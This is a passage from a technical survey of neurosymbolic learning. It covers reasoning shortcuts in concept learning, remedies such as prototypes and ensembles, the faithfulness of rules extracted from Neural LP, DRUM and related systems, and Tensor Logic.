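Reading every image as 0 may be the only shortcut. Suppose one network classifies each image separately, and the data contain every pair of digits whose sum is at most 9. Let a(n) be the digit that the network outputs for an image of n. The rule requires a(m) + a(n) = a(m + n), so a(2) is twice a(1), and so on up to a(9), which is nine times a(1). No digit is larger than 9, so a(1) is either 1, which gives the intended digits, or 0, which gives all zeros.

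A task with one shortcut is therefore not necessarily safer than one with 26, because counting shortcuts identifies the mistakes that fit the labels but doesn't measure how likely training is to produce them. A network can learn to output 0 for every image far more easily than it can learn to recognise ten digits. A single correctly labelled image of any digit except 0 would rule out this all-zeros solution.

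### When correct answers settle the concepts

Counting is still useful because a count of zero comes with a guarantee. In a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues restate, any system that fits the labels as well as possible must also have the right concepts if its task has no shortcuts. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The true predicate values contain everything in the image that bears on the label. Cars that stop for roadworks break this assumption if no predicate stands for roadworks.
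- Each image determines the true values, which fails if a van hides the pavement.
- Each combination of values has exactly one label.
- Spreading probability over two combinations with different labels never makes a label as likely as committing to the better combination. This holds for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, and for Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

The last assumption matters because a network can also mix several remappings, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability. In systems that satisfy the assumption, ruling out every deterministic remapping also rules out the mixtures.

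If the count isn't zero, even unlimited data do not guarantee that a network learns the right concepts. Yang and colleagues proved that unless every label fits exactly one combination of concepts, a sufficiently flexible network can have zero loss on the labels and infinite loss on the concepts.

Deterministic shortcuts are the same for every system whose rule agrees with classical logic when the predicates are either true or false, so switching from DeepProbLog to Logic Tensor Networks or abductive learning removes none of them. The choice of system can still matter in practice, since Takemura and Inoue found that how a system couples its rules to the network is critical to reducing shortcuts.

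The number of mappings that fit depends on the knowledge in the rules, the combinations in the training data, the loss, and the architecture of the network. The first three can be varied in a small example from Marconato and colleagues, which has only two training pairs: a 4 and a 5 labelled with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled with the sum 5. A network that classifies each image separately can get the first sum right in ten ways and the second in six, so 60 mappings fit the labels. One of them turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 4, 1, 3 and 6.

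| What training uses | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The sums, and a loss that requires different outputs for different digits | 36 |
| The sums, and two more pairs: 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Sums and products together do not leave only the intended mapping, although Marconato and colleagues write that they do. Neither operation depends on the order of the digits, so a network that exchanges 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, still gets every sum and product right. Asking which digit is larger removes this last ambiguity.

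A system's architecture can also help guarantee that concept error is low when label error is low. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth studied systems that apply one network separately to each of k inputs. If k copies of one concept never have the same label as k copies of another, the concept error is at most a constant times the k-th root of the label error. Addition meets this condition, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but "do these two digits differ?" does not. With two digits, the label error has to fall by a factor of 100 for the bound to fall by a factor of 10. The guarantee also requires data that contain the informative pairs, and the first row of the table shows what can happen without them.

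### Checking a task before training

A designer can look for shortcuts before training any network, because their definition depends only on rules and combinations. The tool countrss encodes the problem as a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the remappings, then estimates their number. It assumes that the network processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

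In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) determined how hard such questions are in general. A single example, which can be checked quickly, proves that a task has a shortcut, but proving that it has none requires excluding every alternative. They prove that this second problem is coNP-complete, or as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, or as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Choosing the smallest set of corrections from a given list that would remove all shortcuts is NP-hard. No known method solves any of these last three problems quickly in every case.

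A designer can't rule out shortcuts just by testing whether any two concepts are interchangeable. In one example, three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, each one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rule, but shifting all three by one or two steps doesn't, so two shortcuts remain.

These are worst cases, and small tasks are often manageable. Takemura and colleagues used an answer set solver to search for shortcuts in eight tasks from rsbench, a collection built by Bortolotti and colleagues. The solver took about half a second or less per task, but it stopped after 10,000 solutions. The table gives the number of shortcuts when several outputs may share a concept and when each output must have its own. The last column shows how many outputs their step-by-step repair method had to tie to the correct concept to remove every shortcut when sharing was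 allowed.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, sharing allowed | Shortcuts, no sharing | Outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
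| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

MNIST-Half is small enough to check by hand. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the values of 0 and 1. The digits 2, 3 and 4 can be read as 2, 3 and 4, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both unintended mappings give two digits the same value, so requiring a different value for each digit rules them out.

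The arithmetic tasks needed very few corrections. BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images, needed a correction for each of its 21 outputs, which amounts to telling the system what each predicate means. The failures on CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA are puzzling, because fixing every output should leave only one mapping, though choosing the outputs at random succeeded on CLE4EVR in 80% of attempts. For the four tasks that don't use MNIST digits, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial training samples, so the full data might exclude some of the shortcuts they found.

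### One labelled example for each concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to fix the reference of each predicate with as few labels as possible. Their network turns an image into an embedding. For each concept they average the embeddings of its labelled examples, and this average serves as the concept's prototype. The probability that a new image shows a concept depends on how close its embedding z is to the concept's prototype m:

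`P(concept) = exp(−‖z − m‖²) / (the same expression, summed over all competing concepts)`

An image at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, with all other prototypes far away, gets a probability of 0.88 for 4 and 0.12 for 9. Training still uses the rules on unlabelled images, but the rules now act through these distances. This makes it harder for training to turn an image that looks like the labelled 4 into a 9 just to make a sum correct.

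The prototype experiments used three rsbench tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network adds digits, with only some of the possible pairs included. In Kand-Logic, it decides whether coloured shapes form a pattern. These two tasks had one labelled image per concept, while the third, BDD-OIA, had 126 images labelled for all 21 concepts. A second set of networks had no prototypes but was pretrained on the labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies for the first two tasks.

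The table gives the concept F1 score for DeepProbLog. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The score here is an average over all concepts, so a concept that the network never outputs lowers it.

| Task | No concept labels | Labels used beforehand | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic | 25% | 91% | 94% |
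| BDD-OIA | 8% | 5% | 16% |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the improvement clearly came from the prototypes, which raised the semantic loss to 98% and Logic Tensor Networks to 95%. On Kand-Logic, nearly all of the improvement in the concepts came from the labels, since training on the labels beforehand worked almost as well as using the prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that the prototypes helped the final answers more than the concepts.

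The driving result is much weaker. Its F1 of 16% is twice the baseline, but scores varied by about 15 points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. Collapse, the extent to which a network merges different concepts, improved more clearly, falling from 82% to 35%. Most predicates still did not refer reliably to what they named.

Prototypes work if images of the same concept form a cluster in the embedding space. Andolfi and Giunchiglia assume this when they prove that labelling one image per concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every image in which the concept occurs. Digits and coloured shapes form such clusters easily. Images of pedestrians vary more in size, lighting and how much of the person is hidden, which may explain some of the gap.

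Missing labels also lower the score. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no example and to 42% when two had none. For a concept without an example, the method places a prototype at random near the average of the known ones.

Another experiment shows why a few labels aren't enough for an ordinary network. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave a standard DeepProbLog model the same labelled driving images and increased the number of unlabelled ones. Its concepts got worse, while the prototype model's stayed about the same. For an unlabelled image, the standard network's only gradient comes from the rules, so adding more such images gives the shortcut more weight relative to the labels.

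### What the other remedies cost

Labeling the predicates is the surest remedy, but a flexible network may need more labels than expected. Suppose people label both the pedestrian and the red light in every training image that shows a pedestrian but no red light. The network must then map (1, 0) to itself, but (0, 1) and (1, 1) can each still map to any of three combinations, so nine remappings fit and eight of them are shortcuts. A network that sees the whole scene can treat every combination as a separate case, and the number of combinations doubles with each new predicate.

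Labels from a second task can take less work to collect. For the driving example, people could record what an ambulance on an emergency call would have had to do in each scene. With the ambulance's answer second, the labels are "go, go" for an empty scene, "stop, go" for a red light alone, and "stop, stop" whenever there is a pedestrian. Only the two combinations with a pedestrian still share a label, so four remappings fit, including the correct one, and the number of shortcuts drops from 26 to 3. Those three are wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present, which makes no difference to what either vehicle should do.

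Adding a rule sometimes has a similar effect. For systems that also have a predicate for green lights, Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that a light is never both red and green. A network can then no longer output "red light" for a pedestrian who crosses while the light is green. This requires images of such scenes and a correct green_light predicate. A designer can also specify that some combinations are more plausible than others, without forbidding any. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) builds such preferences into the training objective for systems that have only task labels. However, a preference that treats two concepts alike could not help distinguish them.

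Other remedies need no concept labels. Most of them target merged concepts and are powerless against swaps.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | A second network must redraw the image from the concepts | A larger model; for street scenes, outlines of the objects | Swapped concepts still allow a good drawing |
| Contrastive learning | Altered copies of an image must have the same concepts, and other images different ones | Alterations that preserve the meaning | No proof that it removes shortcuts |
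| Entropy | The network must use all concepts about equally often | Very little | The concepts can still be the wrong ones |
| Smoothing | The network may never be fully certain | Very little | An even mixture of two wrong meanings passes |
| Separate processing | Each object goes through the network alone | A reliable way to isolate objects | Inputs must consist of separate objects |

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried several of these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. With DeepProbLog, reconstruction alone gave a concept F1 of 7% and entropy alone gave 1%. Labelling every image of a 4 or a 9 also gave 1%. Combining entropy with these labels gave 96%, as good as prototypes, likely because the labels fix two digits while the entropy term discourages the network from merging the rest. With the same combination, Logic Tensor Networks reached 98%, but the semantic loss reached only 31%. A remedy that works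 in one system may therefore fail in another, even though both have the same shortcuts.

Large pretrained models might supply concept labels at low cost, and they have probably learned to separate common concepts such as colour and shape. Marconato and colleagues advise caution because these models still misidentify some basic visual concepts, and their labels would introduce those errors into training.

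### Making a network uncertain about ambiguous concepts

Designers who can't remove a shortcut can still try to make the network's probabilities reveal it. If the labels can't determine whether a scene contains a pedestrian or a red light, the network should give both a middling probability. In practice, networks tend to be very confident even when their concepts are wrong.

One cause is the assumption that the predicates are independent. Suppose the network gives p = r = 0.5 for a scene with a pedestrian. The probability of "neither" is then 0.25, so P(stop) is only 0.75 and training on the label pushes the outputs away from 0.5. P(stop) reaches 1 only if (1 − p)(1 − r) = 0, so the network must assign probability 1 to at least one predicate, even though the labels don't indicate which.

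A network that can represent dependence between predicates doesn't have this problem. It can assign a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". Each predicate then has a probability of 0.5, but the car certainly has to stop. Designers choose to assume independence, mostly because it speeds up the calculation. Marra and colleagues describe the idea that neural-symbolic systems require this assumption as one of the field's misconceptions.

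The method called bears achieves the same effect by training several networks, each with its own predicates, and averaging their outputs. An extra term in the loss pushes the networks towards different concepts. Suppose three of five networks predict a red light as the reason to stop and the other two predict a pedestrian, each with certainty. The averages are 0.6 for the red light and 0.4 for the pedestrian, and all five networks still predict a stop. If a green light is unambiguous, all five should predict it too, so the averages are uncertain only where more than one concept fits the labels.

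In experiments, bears estimated uncertainty better than other Bayesian methods with only five to ten networks. Training that many still takes several times the computation of training one, and agreement among them doesn't prove that the predicates have their intended meanings, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut. A later method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the predicates over several steps, so later values can depend on earlier ones. It matched or improved on bears in calibration and in the accuracy of its concepts on unfamiliar data.

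Both methods help people make better use of a limited number of labels by showing which concepts the network is least certain about. Neither gives a predicate the right reference by itself. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing concepts this way required fewer concept labels than relying on the uncertainty of an ordinary DeepProbLog-style network, which is often an uninformative measure. In the driving example, annotators would label the scenes with a pedestrian or a red light and could skip the empty roads, where the label "go" already determines both predicates.

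## Whether rules read from the weights describe the model

In the driving examples, people wrote the rule, and training determined what its predicates referred to. Neural LP, DRUM and similar systems instead take their predicates and facts from a knowledge graph, a database of how people or things are related, and use training to find the rules. In these systems, training can't change what a predicate such as brother(x, y) refers to, so the doubt is about the rules. Training produces only weights, and someone has to translate them into text to get a rule such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". That text can be true of families and still misdescribe how the model reaches its answers.

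### Facts as matrices and rules as products

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) presented Neural LP, which turns every relation into a matrix of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each person in the database. The parent matrix has a 1 in ann's row and bob's column if parent(ann, bob) is a fact, and a 0 otherwise.

Multiplying two of these matrices follows two relations in succession. In the product of the parent matrix with itself, the entry for ann and cal is the sum, over every person m, of parent(ann, m) × parent(m, cal). Each term is 1 if m is a child of ann and a parent of cal, and 0 if not. The entry counts the people who link ann to cal, so the conditions of the grandparent rule hold if it is above zero. A rule with three conditions takes three matrices, provided the conditions form a chain, each starting where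 the last one ended.

At each step, Neural LP uses a weighted sum of all the relation matrices, with weights that add up to 1, because gradient descent can adjust weights but can't pick one matrix from a list. Suppose it is learning a two-step rule for the relation uncle. In the first step it gives brother a weight of 0.6 and husband 0.4, and in the second it gives parent 0.4 and aunt 0.6. Multiplying out the two sums produces four chains.

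| Chain | Confidence | Is this an uncle? |
|---|---|---|
| Brother of an aunt | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Sometimes, but it may be the father |
| Brother of a parent | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Yes |
| Husband of an aunt | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Yes |
| Husband of a parent | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | No |

People also use this table to read rules from the model, multiplying the weights along each chain to get its confidence and then sorting the chains by confidence. In the full system, a small recurrent network generates the weights, and a further set of weights lets the model mix in shorter chains. Yang and colleagues deliberately keep the mixture of rules when the trained Neural LP model makes predictions, because they regard the weights as confidences in different rules, not as an approximation to a single rule.

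To score a pair of people, the model multiplies each chain's confidence by the number of paths that fit the chain, then adds the results. A man whose only sister is a girl's mother scores 0.24 as the girl's uncle. Her father, if he has three sisters and is married to her mother, scores 3 × 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.24. A reader can't predict these scores from the ranked list alone, because it gives each chain's confidence but not the number of paths.

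The wrong rule at the top of the table is a side effect of using weighted sums to reduce the number of weights. With 237 relations and three steps, there are more than 13 million chains, but the weighted sums need only 711 weights. *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a single product of such sums contains two rules of length T that share no condition, it also contains at least T − 1 other rules, each with a confidence at least as high as that of the weaker of the two. A chain can therefore rank highly just because it shares a condition with a good rule.

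DRUM adds up several products, each with its own weights. One product can represent "brother of a parent" and another "husband of an aunt", so the model no longer mixes them into "husband of a parent" and "brother of an aunt". Sadeghian and colleagues prove that, with enough products, a model can represent any set of chain rules with any confidences, without adding other rules. They also include a relation that links everything to itself, which lets a product skip a step and represent shorter rules.

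Two computer science students read the ranked lists of rules that Neural LP and DRUM produced for a database of family relations. Without knowing which system had produced which list, they marked the first rule they thought was wrong. For father, they marked the first error after two rules in Neural LP's list and after five in DRUM's. For sister the figures were three and ten, and for uncle they were six in both lists.

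These ratings measure plausibility, because the students judged the rules against what they knew about families and did not compare them with the models' predictions. A list could get a perfect rating even if the model's answers depended on path counts that the list omits. An accurate description of a bad model would be rated poorly.

### Sound, complete and faithful rules

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, objected that researchers often claimed without justification that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model. They replaced these words with properties that someone can prove or disprove:

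- A set of rules is sound if, on every possible database, the model predicts everything that the rules derive.
- It is complete if, on every possible database, the rules derive everything that the model predicts.
- It is faithful if it is both.

"Faithful" has other technical senses in work on knowledge bases. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (Mashkova and Hoehndorf, 2026) applies the word to how a model ranks possible, certain and contradictory statements.

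A set of rules extracted from a model is incomplete if it leaves some of the model's predictions unexplained, and unsound if it explains conclusions the model would not draw. Tena Cucala and colleagues showed that rules extracted from Neural LP can have both faults, and proposed a modified version whose rules are sound and complete. The modified version's accuracy was comparable to the original's on several standard tests.

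### A model that needs two flu patients

*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to DRUM with a very small medical example. The model has a single product with two steps. The first step gives contact a weight of 1, the second gives diagnose a weight of 1, and all other weights are 0. The model predicts a fact only if the fact's score exceeds the prediction threshold of 1.5.

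The score for diagnose(alice, flu) is then the number of alice's contacts who have a flu diagnosis. If bob is the only one, the score is 1 and the model makes no prediction. If carol is one too, the score is 2 and the model diagnoses alice with flu.

The usual way to extract rules is to list every chain whose confidence is above some extraction threshold. Here only one chain has a confidence above 0:

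`diagnose(x, y) :- contact(x, z), diagnose(z, y).`

The rule has confidence 1, and no extraction threshold gives a faithful list. With a threshold below 1, the list includes the rule and is unsound, because the rule derives a diagnosis for alice from contact with bob alone and the model does not. With a threshold of 1 or more, the list is empty. It is then sound, since it derives nothing, but it leaves every diagnosis unexplained.

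Wang and colleagues prove that the rules extracted from DRUM are always sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold. Each extracted rule then has enough confidence for one matching path to raise the score past the prediction threshold, and other paths can only increase the score. A lower extraction threshold doesn't guarantee soundness, and for some models every lower value gives unsound rules.

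The second result is that for some DRUM models, no set of plain Datalog rules is faithful. Datalog is the simple rule language used so far for family relations, with variables but no negation or counting. One might try to repair the flu rule by repeating its conditions:

`diagnose(x, y) :- contact(x, v), diagnose(v, y), contact(x, w), diagnose(w, y).`

This doesn't help, because v and w can both be bob. Any other plain rule that works for all patients fails for the same reason. If it derives alice's diagnosis from her contact with bob and carol, it still applies when bob replaces carol throughout.

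The last rule describes the model exactly if we add the condition `v ≠ w` and assume that different names stand for different people. Wang and colleagues prove that rules extended in this way can faithfully represent any DRUM model, and give an algorithm that finds them.

For example, suppose a model has a prediction threshold of 1 and uses two chains. Each contact with a flu patient adds 0.6 to the score for flu, and each symptom that indicates flu adds 0.5. Two contacts (1.2) or three symptoms (1.5) are enough on their own, so the algorithm doesn't need to count beyond those numbers. It tries every combination of counts up to these limits and keeps those that total more than 1. Apart from redundant combinations, this leaves three rules, which diagnose flu after two contacts, three symptoms, or one of each. The standard method, with its extraction threshold at the sound value of 1, would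 list no rules.

The algorithm is correct, but many real models have too many combinations for it to finish in practice. A database with twelve relations has 600 possible chains of one or two steps, since each relation can run in either direction. Even if each chain is only present or absent, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations.

### What a faithful list costs

Wang and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is to explain only the predictions for a particular database. For each predicted fact, the method finds all the short paths between the fact's two entities, counts how many follow each chain, and writes a rule that requires those counts, each capped at the number that is enough by itself. The rules are sound on any database and cover every prediction on the one they were written for. If someone adds new facts, the model may make predictions that the old rules don't cover.

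The other way is to restrict the model so that a short list can describe it. The SMDRUM variant takes the best path within each product instead of adding paths up, so two flu patients count for no more than one. It still adds across products, so there are too many combinations to extract rules quickly. MMDRUM also takes the best product. Each prediction then depends on a single chain, so a list of all chains with confidence above the prediction threshold is faithful and needs no inequalities. But MMDRUM can't combine two chains between the same pair. For example, it can't learn that someone who was born in a country and lives there is a citizen.

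Wang and colleagues tested the models on predicting missing facts in 13 knowledge-graph datasets. The test data could include entities that were not in the training data. The table gives F1 scores for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 V2 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| NELL-995 V1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 V4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| WN18RR V2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
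| WN18RR V3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

How much the restriction hurts performance depends heavily on the data. On all four FB15k-237 datasets and three of the four from NELL-995, MMDRUM came within two points of DRUM, and on Family it did better. On the four WN18RR datasets it scored between 6 and 14 points lower. Most of the loss on WN18RR V3 was in precision, the share of predictions that are right, which fell from 99.4% to 37.0%. Unlike MMDRUM, DRUM could require several pieces of evidence before making a prediction. MMDRUM's score also collapsed on NELL-995 V1, but for a different reason, since SMDRUM can't count paths either and still scored 81.4.

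Extracting rules from MMDRUM took less than three minutes on every dataset, as did the method for a fixed database. The models were small, with rules of at most two steps and three products.

Rules extracted from DRUM by the standard method explained few of its predictions. On 12 of the datasets (all but Family), Wang and colleagues set the extraction threshold equal to the prediction threshold, which guarantees that the rules are sound, meaning that the model predicts every fact they derive. Across four prediction thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1, the rules derived at most 6.25% of the facts that the models predicted, and in some cases none. A lower extraction threshold could cover more predictions, but soundness would no longer be guaranteed.

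A faithful rule can still be false of the world. One of the ten highest-scoring rules from MMDRUM on the Family data is

`uncle(x, y) :- brother(x, z), uncle(z, y).`

This rule makes some fathers uncles, because a girl's father is often the brother of her uncle. A careful rater would mark the rule as an error. But it correctly describes the model, so it is useful to anyone who wants to find out where the model will go wrong.

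Faithful rules can also be hard to read. Some of the top rules from SMDRUM have four conditions, including some that Wang and colleagues consider irrelevant and a sign of overfitting. They acknowledge that long rules are a limitation and plan to look for methods that favour shorter ones.

Similar guarantees exist for some graph neural networks, which are more flexible models that compute an embedding for each entity in a knowledge graph from those of its neighbours. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) restricts these networks to be monotonic, so increasing an input never lowers a score. Faithful rules with inequalities can then explain the networks' predictions, and the networks perform comparably to standard models.

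### Rounding a mixture to a single program

Much of the trouble with DRUM comes from predictions that many weak rules support together. ∂ILP instead tries to end training with a single program. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) define every predicate by at most two rules and give a weight to each possible pair of rules. A softmax function turns the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. At each step of inference, the system applies all the pairs and averages their conclusions, weighted by these probabilities.

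After training ∂ILP, Evans and Grefenstette measure how "fuzzy" the solution is by the entropy of the probabilities, which is zero when one pair of rules has all of the probability. They report zero entropy on tasks with error-free data, unless training got stuck in a local minimum. When the entropy is zero, the rules people read are the ones the system uses. When the probability is spread out, the extracted program can differ from the model, because extraction keeps every rule with a probability above 0.1, a cut-off they call arbitrary. A rule with a probability of 0.15 in the model, for example, counts fully in the program. ∂ILP needs so much memory that they tested it only on tasks with little training data.

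The choice of cut-off matters more for larger mixtures. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, describe a system whose rules can have branches and loops as well as chains. Each place in a rule holds a weighted mixture of predicates, and someone has to decide which of them to write down. They tried different ways of doing this and found that none worked best for every rule. For their main tests they took the most heavily weighted predicates in each place until these made up 25% of the total weight, and joined them with "or". One result was this rule for nieces, where the semicolon means "or":

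`niece(x, y) :- niece(x, z), (aunt(y, x) ; uncle(y, x)), brother(y, z).`

The second condition allows y to be an aunt, but the third requires y to be someone's brother, so the rule never finds an aunt's niece. Johnson and colleagues think the model was split between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts, and that the printed rule shows this conflict.

They also measured how much extracting the rules reduced accuracy. The table shows how often the correct answer to a query ranked first, averaged over ten training runs.

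| Dataset | GLIDR with its learned weights | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| Kinships | 73.5% | 61.7% |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 87.8% | 71.2% |

On Family, the rules and the model must therefore have given different rankings for about a quarter of the queries. The share could be higher, because both can be wrong on the same query in different ways. The extracted rules are still useful for prediction, but they would often mislead a person who relied on them to understand the model.

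*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) avoids this loss through the arithmetic it uses. It adds a choice operator to propositional logic. The formula `[a, b] and c` stands for either "a and c" or "b and c", and training decides between them. Each option has a weight between 0 and 1, and the calculation ensures that exactly one weight in each choice is above one half. Extracting a formula means keeping the option with that weight and dropping the others.

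Whether the extracted formula agrees with the model depends on how the model computes "and" and "or". Suppose option a has a weight of 0.6 and a truth value of 0.7, while option b has a weight of 0.4 and a truth value of 0. If "and" is multiplication, the choice has the value 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which rounds to false. The extracted formula, however, is true, because rounding the weights and truth values first selects option a and makes it true.

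Bizzaro and Daniele use Gödel logic, in which "and" is the minimum and "or" is the maximum. The same choice then has the value min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6, which rounds to true. The minimum of two numbers is above one half exactly when both are, and the maximum is above one half exactly when at least one is. "Not a" is 1 − a, which moves a value to the other side of one half. As long as no value is exactly one half, rounding the values before evaluating a formula therefore gives the same answer as rounding the result, for every formula and every input. So the extracted formula matches all of the model's yes-or-no decisions at any point in training.

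The minimum and maximum each pass a gradient to only one of their inputs, so training can easily get stuck. Bizzaro and Daniele counter this by adding random noise to the weights during training. On 12 tabular classification datasets, their model, Logic of Hypotheses, had a mean F1 of 0.85 before and after rounding. MLLP, an earlier rule learner that uses multiplication, scored 0.87 with its learned weights and 0.84 after rounding, while ordinary neural networks scored 0.89. Logic of Hypotheses fell clearly behind MLLP's rounded rules only on the two tasks with the most classes. On a chess endgame task with 18 classes, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.74 for those rules and 0.82 for a neural network.

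### Naming symbols after training

Some rule learners also invent predicates, which have no name until a person gives them one. Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP to recognise even numbers from two given predicates, zero(x) and succ(x, y), where the second means that y comes directly after x. One solution was

`target(x) :- zero(x).`
`target(x) :- target(y), pred(y, x).`
`pred(x, y) :- succ(x, z), succ(z, y).`

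The system invented pred, and its rule shows that pred(x, y) means y = x + 2. Readers can work this out without testing examples, because the definition leads back to a given predicate. They can also use an invented predicate's definition to correct a mistaken interpretation. In another task, Evans and Grefenstette describe an invented predicate as holding when x is three greater than y, but its rules show that y is three greater than x. They use the second meaning when they enter the predicate as background knowledge for the next task.

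A symbol that a network computes from images has no such definition. Bizzaro and Daniele studied this case with a visual version of tic-tac-toe, in which each of the nine squares is a picture of a handwritten digit. A 0 stands for X, a 1 for O and a 2 for a blank square. An image network with three outputs processes each square, and a layer of learned logic combines the results. The only label is whether X has won, so the training data doesn't specify what the three outputs should mean.

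After training, Bizzaro and Daniele named each output X, O or blank according to the digits it responded to. These names depend on what the network does, whereas KBANN's extraction method carried the old names over to the new rules. If a network used its first output for O and its second for X, the outputs would be labelled in that order, so the swap would not mislead anyone.

These names let them read and test the extracted formulas. Over 30 training runs, the version of their model that learns an "or" of several "and"s had a mean F1 of 0.97 on pictures, and its formulas scored 0.99. The formulas probably did better because misread digits did not affect them. In four of the runs, the formula was exactly right, with one "and" for each of the eight lines of three Xs. Differentiable Logic Networks, which learn which logical operation each unit should perform, scored 0.96 with their learned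 weights but 0.37 after rounding, below the 0.39 that a model would score by always giving the more common answer.

Naming outputs after training still requires testing them on labelled pictures of digits, and the names are only as reliable as that test. Some names also have less support than others. The correct formula mentions only X, so a network can learn to recognise every win without telling O from a blank square.

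## Symbols as vectors and rules as tensor operations

Neural LP multiplies relation matrices to follow a chain of facts. In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) goes further and argues that a logical rule and a neural network layer are the same kind of equation. He proposes a programming language made up only of such equations, which operate on tensors, arrays of numbers with any number of indices (a matrix has two). Even if he is right, people may still find a network harder to read than a rule.

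### A rule and a layer in the same form

The example in *Tensor Logic* is the rule for aunts:

`aunt(x, z) :- sister(x, y), parent(y, z).`

Suppose Ann shares a mother with Bob and a father with Eve. Bob and Eve are not related to each other, and they have a child, Cal. Eve has another child, Fay, from an earlier marriage, and Bob has another sister, Dora. The facts fit into two small matrices, and multiplying them gives a third:

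```
sister  bob eve     parent  cal fay     product  cal fay
ann      1   1      bob      1   0      ann       2   1
dora     1   0      eve      1   1      dora      1   0
```

The entry for ann and cal is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, because Ann is Cal's aunt through both parents. A step function, which returns 1 for anything above 0 and 0 otherwise, turns the 2 into a 1. The result is the aunt relation as the rule defines it. DRUM keeps such counts, so plain rules can misdescribe it.

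Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, checked this equivalence on 1,972 people from the Bible, with 1,727 parent-child links. In each round, their program for computing ancestors multiplies the ancestor matrix by the parent matrix, adds the links found so far and applies the step function. After 74 rounds it had found 33,945 ancestor links. Shah and Zadrozny confirmed that another round would add none and that nobody was their own ancestor. The program involved no training, so every symbol kept its role and reference from the database.

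A layer of a neural network also multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function. Domingos gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 1.9, −0.7 and 3. For inputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, the weighted sum is 1.9 − 0.7 = 1.2, and the step function returns 1. Other networks keep this form but replace the step function with another function. Domingos writes a whole transformer, the type of network behind large language models, in about a dozen equations.

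The shared form leaves room for very different behaviour. A negative weight allows an additional input to cancel a conclusion, while an additional fact in the aunt program can only add conclusions. The choice of function matters too. This is what happens to the aunt relation if the S-shaped sigmoid, common in neural networks, replaces the step:

| Pair | Sum | Step function | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
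| Ann and Cal | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Ann and Fay | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Dora and Cal | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Dora and Fay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The sigmoid gives Ann a higher score as Cal's aunt than as Fay's, and gives Dora a score of 0.5 as the aunt of a child she has no connection with. Designers can shift and steepen the curve to reduce these effects, but the step function itself gives no gradient. Shah and Zadrozny suggest a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which uses the step to compute the answer but calculates the gradient as if the step had a slope.

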